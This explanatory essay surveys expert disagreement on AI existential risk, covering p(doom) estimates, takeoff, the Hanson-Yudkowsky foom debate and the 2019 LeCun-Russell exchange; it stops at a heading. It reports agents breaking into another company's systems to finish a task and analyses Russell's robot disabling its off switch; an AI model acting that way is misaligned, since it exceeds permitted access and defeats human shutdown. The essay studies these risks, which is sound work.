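# How expert disagreement in AI safety forms, becomes public, and changes over time

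## Who the experts are and what they disagree about

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers in the field, and those who follow it from neighbouring fields, disagree widely about the size of the danger. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control a superhuman system indefinitely, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, treats these two estimates as the ends of the range.

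Many others fall between them. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with LeCun, said about 20 percent in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now forecasts AI progress, said 70 percent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, said over 80 percent, and added that two years earlier he would have said about 20. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011 and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. These figures come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. All the researchers it quotes had signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so its range covers only people who were already worried.

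### The groups

AI safety researchers work to understand or reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Some work at the companies that build it, such as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Some hold university posts, like Stuart Russell at Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Others work at non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which takes a mathematical approach. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the non-profit side a small world and gives the example of Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board. Alarm shared by ten people in such a circle is therefore weaker evidence than alarm shared by ten people who formed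 their views independently.

Machine-learning researchers outside safety build and study AI systems but don't focus on catastrophic risk. LeCun is the best-known sceptic of that risk among them, though Bengio came from the same field and reached a very different view.

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software, surveillance, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Timnit Gebru, the most prominent of them, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. Some in this group see talk of human extinction as a distraction from those harms, while others also work on AI safety.

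Then there are forecasters, who may know little about neural networks but have practice making numerical predictions about uncertain events. The best of them, "superforecasters", are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions.

People also come to AI safety from other fields. Just after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then set up an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. Timothy Gowers says he joined its advisory panel because he does not know how worried he ought to be, and that he is not an expert (Gowers 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

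News outlets tend to group the people in this debate by attitude. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) sorts them into "safetyists", effective altruists, accelerationists and several other groups. These labels help explain the politics, but they are a poor guide to what anyone knows. For example, the article describes effective altruists as mainly funders of safety research, but it also lists Yudkowsky among them, who has spent his career doing that research.

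None of these groups is "the experts" in the way that structural engineers are the experts on bridges. The technology in dispute does not exist yet, and skill at a neighbouring task carries over only in part. Of the 111 AI researchers and engineers in Field's survey, 63 percent had at most heard the name of one of the basic ideas in safety research. The safety researchers, for their part, knew less about some of the standard machinery of the field. (They were about a tenth of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship, so this is a hint and no more.)

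Forecasters have a different difficulty, which is testing their predictions. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularized superforecasting, taught people to predict something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that waiting is an unsatisfactory test when the event is everyone's death. Tetlock has since joined a project that also asks about smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths, because people will be around to see whether those happen. The strongest criticism comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to behave much like earlier technologies. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that estimates of extinction risk, unlike almost every other number policymakers see, come from no validated model or method.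 Hinton, who is far more worried than they are, largely agrees, and told the BBC that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

### Five terms

**p(doom)** is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It means little without an outcome, a date and a set of conditions. Christiano specified all three in 2023 and gave separate probabilities for two outcomes. He put 20 percent on most humans dying within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46 percent on humanity having somehow irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years.

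A forecast's conditions, such as its time frame, are easily lost when others repeat it. In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him exactly but a few lines later gave the same figure as the risk "by 2030". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made the same change and attributed the forecast to a whistleblower. The whistleblower was Jacob Coxon, a colleague of Hubinger's who had just resigned, and his own post mentioned the end of the decade but gave no percentage. The articles seem to have conflated the two posts. The error matters because, if the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, 10 percent by 2036 would mean only about 4 percent by the end of 2030.

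**Timelines** are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He separately forecasts how long employers would take to put it to use. People who skip that second step often mistake a forecast about ability for one about unemployment.

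**Takeoff** is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It would be fast if AI went from matching human scientists to far surpassing them within a year, and slow if that took thirty years. Fast-takeoff scenarios usually depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the systems that follow them and each improvement speeds up the next. Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his own understanding. He writes that it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

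**Alignment** is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains how this can fail with a recent case in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems to solve a problem people had set them, though nobody had chosen that method.

**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that very different goals lead a capable agent to the same sub-goals. For example, a system that books flights and a system that proves theorems will both do their jobs better with more computing power, and neither can do its job if it is switched off. Experts disagree about whether real systems will behave this way. In one of the two outlooks that Field found among AI researchers, future AI is a tool with no goals or drives of its own, which people can turn off if it misbehaves.

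### What there is to disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyzes the arguments of podcast guests and sorts their premises into five kinds: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The distinction is useful because disagreement over each kind needs a different remedy.

Resolving a dispute over present facts requires data. In November 2026, after four of its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones, so outsiders cannot tell whether to believe the figure, though anyone with access to that evidence could make some progress on the question.

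Documents cannot settle a disagreement over forecasts. Hubinger rates the danger from current models as "low", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. He fears a later superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, so pointing to the blunders of today's chatbots does not answer his concern. People with opposed forecasts can still work together. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors on it expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor do not, but the two sides wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

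Some disagreements are about cause and effect. LeCun expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulation by hostile AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he expects countermeasures to keep up with attacks as they have before. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more while the system rewrites itself. The two could agree on everything AI can do today and still disagree about what it would take to keep AI safe. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society can keep AI under sufficient control without solving alignment.

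Some disagreements arise because two people use one word for different things. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that pessimists treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, whereas he sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. That may settle the dispute over the word, but it doesn't address Pinker's further point that knowledge of the world comes only through observation and experiment, which is a causal claim about what would slow a clever machine down.

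People with different values can agree on what will happen and still disagree about how bad it would be. Suppose AI permanently takes over running the world, and human welfare rises fast. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people who give great weight to the far future would call this an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost most of what it might have become. Someone else might call it a good outcome, and would then report a much lower p(doom) despite expecting the same future.

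The sixth disagreement is over policy. Two people who both put the risk at 10 percent can want opposite laws, because one concludes that nobody should be allowed to build the technology and the other that a careful developer must build it before a careless one does. Coxon and Hubinger, who both think that AI could kill everyone, come close to this case. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic of racing because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly, and that Hubinger believes the company is trying its best, though he admits it has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Even people who agree on slowing down can disagree about how to do it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon shared a platform in September 2026, but Sanders wants a treaty with China, while Bannon wants to cut China off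 from American AI.

A single p(doom), or estimated probability of AI catastrophe, doesn't show the reasoning behind it. *If Anyone Builds It*, which presents the danger as extreme, objects that one person may give a high number because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. Only the second person has much reason to campaign for a treaty.

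### A quarrel between two people who agree

Some apparent disagreements fit none of the six. Two invented experts, Ruth and Tomas, hold identical beliefs. Both think there is a 20 percent chance that someone builds superhuman AI by 2035 and an 80 percent chance by 2100. Both think that, if someone does, there is a 40 percent chance that people lose control of their future for good soon afterwards, and that in a quarter of those cases most people die. For simplicity, this example assumes that any disaster happens in the same year the AI is built.

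| Question | Their shared answer |
|---|---|
| Will people lose control for good, if someone builds superhuman AI? | 40% |
| Will most people die, if someone builds it? | 10% (a quarter of 40%) |
| Will most people die because of it by 2100? | 8% (80% of 10%) |
| Will most people die because of it by 2035? | 2% (20% of 10%) |

A journalist asks each of them for a p(doom). Ruth takes this to mean the first question and answers 40 percent, while Tomas takes it to mean the last and answers 2 percent. The journalist reports a twentyfold split in the headline, even though the two experts don't disagree on anything.

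Published estimates can mislead in the same way. Hinton has said his own impression is that the risk is above 50 percent, but he gives 10 to 20 percent when he accounts for the opinions of people who disagree with him. Even PauseAI, a campaign group that compiled its *List of p(doom) values* to argue for halting AI development, warns that the people on the list use different definitions and often leave out the date.

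### Where the disagreement shows

Outsiders mostly learn of these disputes in one of six ways.

- Forum posts: researchers argue in the open on sites such as LessWrong, where *Yudkowsky on Don't use p(doom)* drew a reply suggesting that people compare policies instead of probabilities.
- Papers: these set out a position at enough length for opponents to answer it thesis by thesis, as Kokotajlo's group did with Narayanan and Kapoor.
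- Surveys: one questionnaire goes to many people, and most of them ignore it (about nine in ten, in Field's case).
- Open letters: in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.
- Testimony: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models, a position that The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* describes him as softening by mid-2025.
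- Resignations: Coxon's brought a senior colleague's private estimate into the open, in a post with more than 10 million views.

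## From mailing lists to machine-learning conferences, 2000 to 2020

The modern argument over AI risk began around 2000 on internet mailing lists, among transhumanists, who hope that technology will take people beyond their biological limits. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to arrive as soon as possible. He thought that a mind much cleverer than ours would also be morally better, because he had worked out his own ethics by thinking and because nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he looks back on this argument, which he made in 1997, as an embarrassing mistake.

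Yudkowsky and Ruby, in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, date Yudkowsky's change of mind to roughly 2000 to 2003, with the last step in 2003. From then on he held that an AI would pursue whatever goals its makers had built into it. He thought most possible goals leave out nearly everything people care about, so a superintelligence would be dangerous by default, and somebody had to work out how to give it the right goals before anybody built it. The Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded to hasten superintelligence and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up that problem. By his own account, published five years afterwards when he had a new position to defend, he gave up the old view through much the same kind of reasoning that had led him to it.

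### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Yudkowsky shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists the two as its main writers from 2006 to 2009, when the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored it. In late 2008 they argued there about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind, which they called "foom". The 730-page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later collected the posts, along with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman.

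Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to transform the world. Haggstrom (2013) explains that Hanson thought people would learn to copy human brains into software, and that cheap copies of workers would then upend the labour market and the whole economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to a scenario in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until, within weeks or even hours, one system can take over the world.

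Yudkowsky's case, in *Whence Your Abstractions?* and the posts around it, started from the idea that evolution and human thought are both processes that find rare, good designs among a vast number of bad ones. A car whose parts were shuffled at random, for example, would almost never drive. For most of history, he argued, these processes stayed nearly fixed while their products accumulated. Evolution produced cats without being redesigned by them, and people invented science while still thinking with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Occasionally something did improve the process itself, as sexual reproduction improved evolution, and each time everything afterwards went faster. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no fixed part.

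He compared this to folding a graph in on itself. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, the graph of distance over time is a straight line. If the speed instead grows with the distance already covered, the line becomes an exponential curve. He expected a system that works on itself to either stall or explode. A program that speeds up other programs, for example, soon stalls when someone runs it on its own code. A summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the chance of anything in between, such as progress at a human pace, as "unbelievably low".

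Hanson looked at past growth instead. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry had each made growth much faster. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he says that such jumps are very rare, that the gains spread more equally with each one, and that the main cause each time seems to have been a better way of sharing innovations. If the next jump follows the pattern, it will lift a large part of the economy together rather than a single project. He also doubted that intelligence has one master trick. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that living things and industries improve through many small changes and that he expected the same of intelligence.

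Yudkowsky replied that anyone who puts farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category has nearly assumed the conclusion. He gave two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. One relies on the fact that it has killed other people, and the other on knowing what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Hanson's forecast was of the first kind, an outside view, and Yudkowsky wanted the second, an inside view. Hanson answered that everybody understands new things through ideas built for old ones, and that thousands of researchers had tested the ideas he was using over decades of work on economic growth. Both points are fair, because the outside view is only as good as the choice of past cases, and in 2008 nobody understood the mechanism of a self-improving AI nearly as well as doctors understand hemlock.

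### The self-improvement model

A small model shows what the two were disagreeing about. Let I be an AI system's ability at AI research, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = I^k

The exponent k says how strongly a gain in ability speeds up the next gain. Yudkowsky's folded graph is the same model in other words. In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion* he describes taking a curve y = F(t) and rewriting it as dy/dt = F(y). If ability would have grown as t^k with a fixed designer, folding that curve gives the equation above. With a starting ability of 1, it has these solutions:

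| k | Ability at time t | Time taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. If k is below 1, the doublings get slower, so the system keeps improving but never explodes. If k is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If k is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. For k = 2, the doubling times of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to 1, so the formula gives infinite ability at t = 1.

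Small differences in k greatly change the result. By t = 9, a system with k = 0.9 has multiplied its ability about 600 times, while one with k = 1.1 has multiplied it ten billion times. Nobody in 2008 could measure k to within a tenth. A commenter replying to Yudkowsky in the same thread made nearly the same point, saying it was an open question which AIs, if any, would have the extra feedback he described.

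The philosopher Toby Ord later derived k, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from an economist's formula in which the pace of discovery is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is what they have achieved so far. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, and β is above zero because people find the easy ideas first. When AI systems do the research, A measures how efficiently they run. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting that into the formula gives k = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes only if λ is larger than β, which means the extra researchers speed up discovery more than the shortage of easy ideas slows it down.

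Ord does not take the infinity literally, since some limit would stop the process first. He also finds that an explosion is harder to get than the simple equation suggests. Building and testing each new system takes time, and if that time cannot fall below some minimum, ability cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity, as in dI/dt = I log I, so stalling and exploding are not the only possibilities.

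The model also separates how fast ability grows from whether one project gets far ahead, two questions that the debate often treated as one. Suppose two projects start with abilities of 1 and 0.9 and keep their discoveries secret. With k = 2, the leader reaches 100 at t = 0.99, when the follower is at about 8. With k = 1, the leader stays 11 percent ahead, and with k = 1/2, its lead shrinks to about 2 percent by t = 10. If the projects instead share every discovery, both improve at the same rate, set by their average ability. Even with k = 2, the leader is then still only 0.1 ahead when both are in the hundreds.

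So a person can expect explosive growth without expecting one project to take over. Hanson's position was close to this. The long history he relied on may have had a k above 1. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population, which is the k = 2 pattern. On Hanson's reading, the gains from that acceleration spread more and more widely. Yudkowsky's argument required both a k above 1 and a project that could keep its discoveries to itself for long enough.

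Yudkowsky and Hanson each conceded some points. Yudkowsky accepted that most AIs would not take off, and that a self-improving process with a flat output could stay stuck "for a billion years". He later wrote that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had advanced faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had pictured when arguing with Hanson. Hanson called his own historical evidence useful but weak. According to AI Impacts, he would also like to see examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. If such innovations were common in AI, one project could more easily pull ahead of the others.

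Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave up his main claim. They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson restated his case in 2013. The list of posts in LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* includes one on which they agreed, about having one's body frozen after death. Their continued disagreement about AI bothered Yudkowsky because a theorem by Robert Aumann implies that ideally rational people should not knowingly keep disagreeing. Yudkowsky wrote that they saw the problem so differently that each found it more obvious that the other was wrong than that the other was rational.

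### Karnofsky changes his mind

Holden Karnofsky started the charity evaluator GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007, and in the same year some of Yudkowsky's supporters told him about AI risk. His views are unusually well documented because he wrote them down at several points as they developed. On the GiveWell blog (2010), he said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, that the Singularity Institute was nevertheless a poor place to give money, and that he was open to changing his mind in either direction. A year later he debated this with Jaan Tallinn, who supported the institute. In the transcript, GiveWell (2011), Tallinn suggested research on "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky objected that such work was far too early, like designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

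Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published his full critique in 2012. He made three main objections.

Karnofsky's first objection was that the institute's own plan was extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if the institute built an all-powerful AI with goals it had proved to be safe and a hundred brilliant people had checked the proof. The proof might contain a mistake or rest on a bad definition of safety, and nobody would have tested any of it. He wrote that complicated plans usually fail when people cannot try them out and correct them.

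Karnofsky then suggested that advanced AI could be built as "tool AI" and work like Google Maps, which scores many routes and shows the best one, leaving a person to decide whether to drive it. In his view, agents and tools both calculate which action would score highest, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it. Programmers could build a tool by leaving out the instruction to act, and it would have no reason to deceive anybody. He complained that the institute assumed AI would be an agent and almost never defended that assumption.

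He also thought its scenario depended on too many specific guesses, including a sudden jump from the narrow programs of the time to a general intelligence. He saw an over 90 percent chance that its distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would prove meaningless or irrelevant.

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky wrote that it had few impressive endorsements and avoided tests of its own abilities, and that its supporters thought themselves unusually rational but had achieved little to support this. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leaders did too.

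Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the objections were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. He added in a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that comprehensive changes were under way. Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that a tool would need most of the same safety work as an agent. A tool that plans better than people will often produce plans they cannot check, such as a DNA sequence that it predicts will cure cancer. It then has to choose what to tell them, so somebody has to define a good explanation. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease and the system reports that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost.

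Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had overlooked something obvious. Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good and other pioneers had thought about the dangers of AI without proposing tools as the answer. He added that most software is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A car's stability control and a high-speed trading program both act without asking, because waiting for a person would take too long. He ended by arguing that full-time specialists should choose between the designs.

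Later developments partly supported both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. The first widely used chatbots were closer to what Karnofsky had described, since they answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Companies then turned the same models into agents, largely for the reason Yudkowsky had given.

Karnofsky explained his change of mind in 2016, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. It depended on his answer to why so few experts shared the institute's worry. In 2012 he assumed that some experts had strong counterarguments but had not bothered to reply, and his best guess was that these arguments concerned tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning, he got the impression that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the subject, or were afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing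 it.

The largest change came with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made the institute's arguments more carefully. He says he would have strongly predicted that machine-learning researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none of the machine-learning researchers among the critics used his argument about tools. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. This approach seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. By early 2015 he thought the risk was real. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field is "the locus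 of relevant expertise" on that risk.

This is good evidence of how one careful person revised a view. His theory about what the experts knew implied a prediction about the book, and the prediction failed. His change of mind is much weaker evidence about AI. Learning that there is no strong hidden counterargument removes a reason for dismissing a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. His social surroundings also changed in those years. He had grown more positive about effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and he says this made him more inclined to trust arguments from their community. He also says he isn't certain he was right to change his mind.

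Funding for the field then grew. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, to pass on to researchers. Karnofsky's grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, helped fund the same grants. The next year, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that AI risk would be a major priority and that Open Philanthropy was placing a larger "bet" on it than on its other areas. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* later described everyone in the field as "contentedly flush with cash", thanks to donors such as Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. The field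 came to depend on very few donors, so one person's change of mind could decide which research went ahead.

### A small circle

The same few people appear throughout these events. Carl Shulman wrote guest posts for the Hanson debate, was among those who first interested Karnofsky in the subject, and helped write Yudkowsky's reply to him. Muehlhauser answered Karnofsky's critique and commissioned a summary of the Hanson debate. Karnofsky posted his critique only on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded in 2009, because he believed everyone interested would see it there. The notes in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) show that in October 2013 he was still questioning Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser closely about who did what at the institute.

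This closeness had benefits, because opponents knew each other's work better than in most public disputes. Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rational thinking before he criticised the institute, and Muehlhauser could correct a draft before it appeared. But a newcomer had to read hundreds of pages to take part, and people willing to do that probably already thought the subject was important. Surveys of AI researchers reached a far wider group but collected more estimates than arguments.

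People wrote about these disagreements more often than they tested them. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly from evolution and economic history, because no AI could yet do AI research. Yudkowsky offered to show a neutral judge how any precise design for a tool AI would go wrong, but Karnofsky had only a rough sketch of one. Karnofsky also made the clearest failed prediction of the period, which was about how people would receive a book.

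### Machine-learning researchers join in

Bostrom's book introduced the argument to people who built AI systems. Karnofsky heard from friends in machine learning that many of its points were new to their colleagues. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI, and an open letter followed. Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but reports from the meeting convinced him that the experts had no decisive objection they hadn't yet raised.

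Many researchers remained unconvinced. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might be real one day, but that nobody could usefully work on it yet. Hanson held a similar view for different reasons. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that people would understand the problem better later, and he feared that if early alarms came to nothing, the public would ignore a justified one. Waiting is reasonable if there will be plenty of warning and a solution can be found quickly, but someone who expects a sudden takeoff, or a solution that takes decades, has reason to start early.

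### The coffee robot, 2019

In 2019 several leading researchers argued in public, in Facebook comments, about instrumental convergence, the idea that different goals lead to the same sub-goals. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, posted an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, and that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse the two. Elliot Olds, a commenter, replied that the worry did not depend on such a drive. Olds argued that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist being switched off, because it would make less money if it were off.

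Russell expressed this mathematically. In his example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off first, but the robot has a button that disables the human. If the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a fear of death or a wish for power.

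LeCun replied that only a fool would build such a robot. He said designers would include safeguards in its objective and keep the ability to add more. He also argued that a powerful machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second AI built only to stop it would win because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador questioned whether attacking people would ever be the best plan, since they might retaliate.

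Both replies fit into Russell's example. If the designers subtract a penalty c for pressing the button, the robot should press it only when p is greater than c. If pressing leads to retaliation that stops the coffee with probability q, the robot should press only when p is greater than q. Russell was therefore right about the robot he had described, though LeCun and Zador were also right that a somewhat different robot would behave. The open question was whether designers of much more capable systems would think of every penalty they needed. Russell seemed to treat the replies as mistakes in arithmetic, asking whether 2 + 2 was no longer 4. LeCun compared the robot to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would build one.

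Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, similarly asked why anybody would build machines that did not share human values. Russell answered that people already did. AI systems normally pursue a fixed objective, and social media companies had set theirs to maximise clicks. Richard Mallah added that there are too many exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to release a system before getting it right.

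Yoshua Bengio then tried to sum up the disagreement, which he thought came down to whether people could handle the gap between the goals they give a machine and what they really want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not, given what was at stake. That would make it partly a disagreement about values. Bengio also warned that somebody might release a harmful AI deliberately or out of greed, a danger the others had mostly ignored.

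LeCun answered that societies have corrected bad objectives for thousands of years, using education for children and laws for companies. He argued that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly, and pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took the same example as proof of his own point, since intelligent people had given Facebook's extremely powerful platform the wrong objective in the first place.

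LeCun said that a threat to humanity's existence has to be designed as one. Russell replied that nobody designed oil companies to endanger the climate, yet they pursued profit and outmanoeuvred the people who tried to stop them.

When Bengio worried about an AI clever enough to defeat attempts to set its goals, LeCun proposed using an equally powerful AI to set them. Bengio objected that in existing methods where one network judges another, the judge tends to be biased, and a system trained against a fixed judge learns to produce a single kind of answer. LeCun also said that almost no AI system of the day acted autonomously, and that without the beginnings of a design for one they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Companies have since built such systems, including the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers to finish a task. The behavior of those agents supports Russell's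 claim that harmful sub-goals can arise without anyone putting them in, but it doesn't settle LeCun's claim that engineers will correct such faults before the damage becomes catastrophic.

Near the end, LeCun said he thought they might agree that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives, must do so whenever bad effects appear, and should have an easy way to teach it smaller corrections. He thought the remaining disagreement was over whether people might accidentally build a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio replied that as systems grow more powerful, they get better at exploiting flaws in their objectives, and each flaw does more damage, which leaves less time to react. The exchange stalled there, with everyone accepting that there would be mistakes but no one proposing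 an observation that would show whether people could fix them in time.

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, a safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, thought the participants had argued about the wrong question. He thought they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the real world and the range of goals an AI might plausibly have. Russell's example shows only that it can be. A commenter on *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and More* thought the disagreement came from different working habits. Russell wanted a theory before anybody built the machine, while LeCun expected to build it and fix problems as they came up, as engineers had done with other technologies. People who have seen one approach succeed throughout their careers are unlikely to abandon it over a comment thread, and Turner did not think anyone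 had significantly changed their mind.

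## Alignment researchers argue with one another, 2021 to 2024

LeCun and Russell had argued about whether there was a danger at all, but the sharpest disputes of the next few years were among researchers who agreed that there was. In late 2021 Yudkowsky held long typed conversations with other safety researchers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the transcripts. His main opponent was Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. Christiano was the more optimistic of the two, although most people would call the estimates he gave in 2023 of the chance of catastrophe pessimistic.

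The series covered a wide range of topics, according to MIRI's index. Richard Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's notion of "consequentialism", meaning the choice of actions by their results, helped much in predicting what powerful AI would do. Yudkowsky predicted that governments would not prepare for AI or coordinate over it. He and Rohin Shah discussed why a system's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour. He and Christiano argued mostly about takeoff.

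### How sudden would it be?

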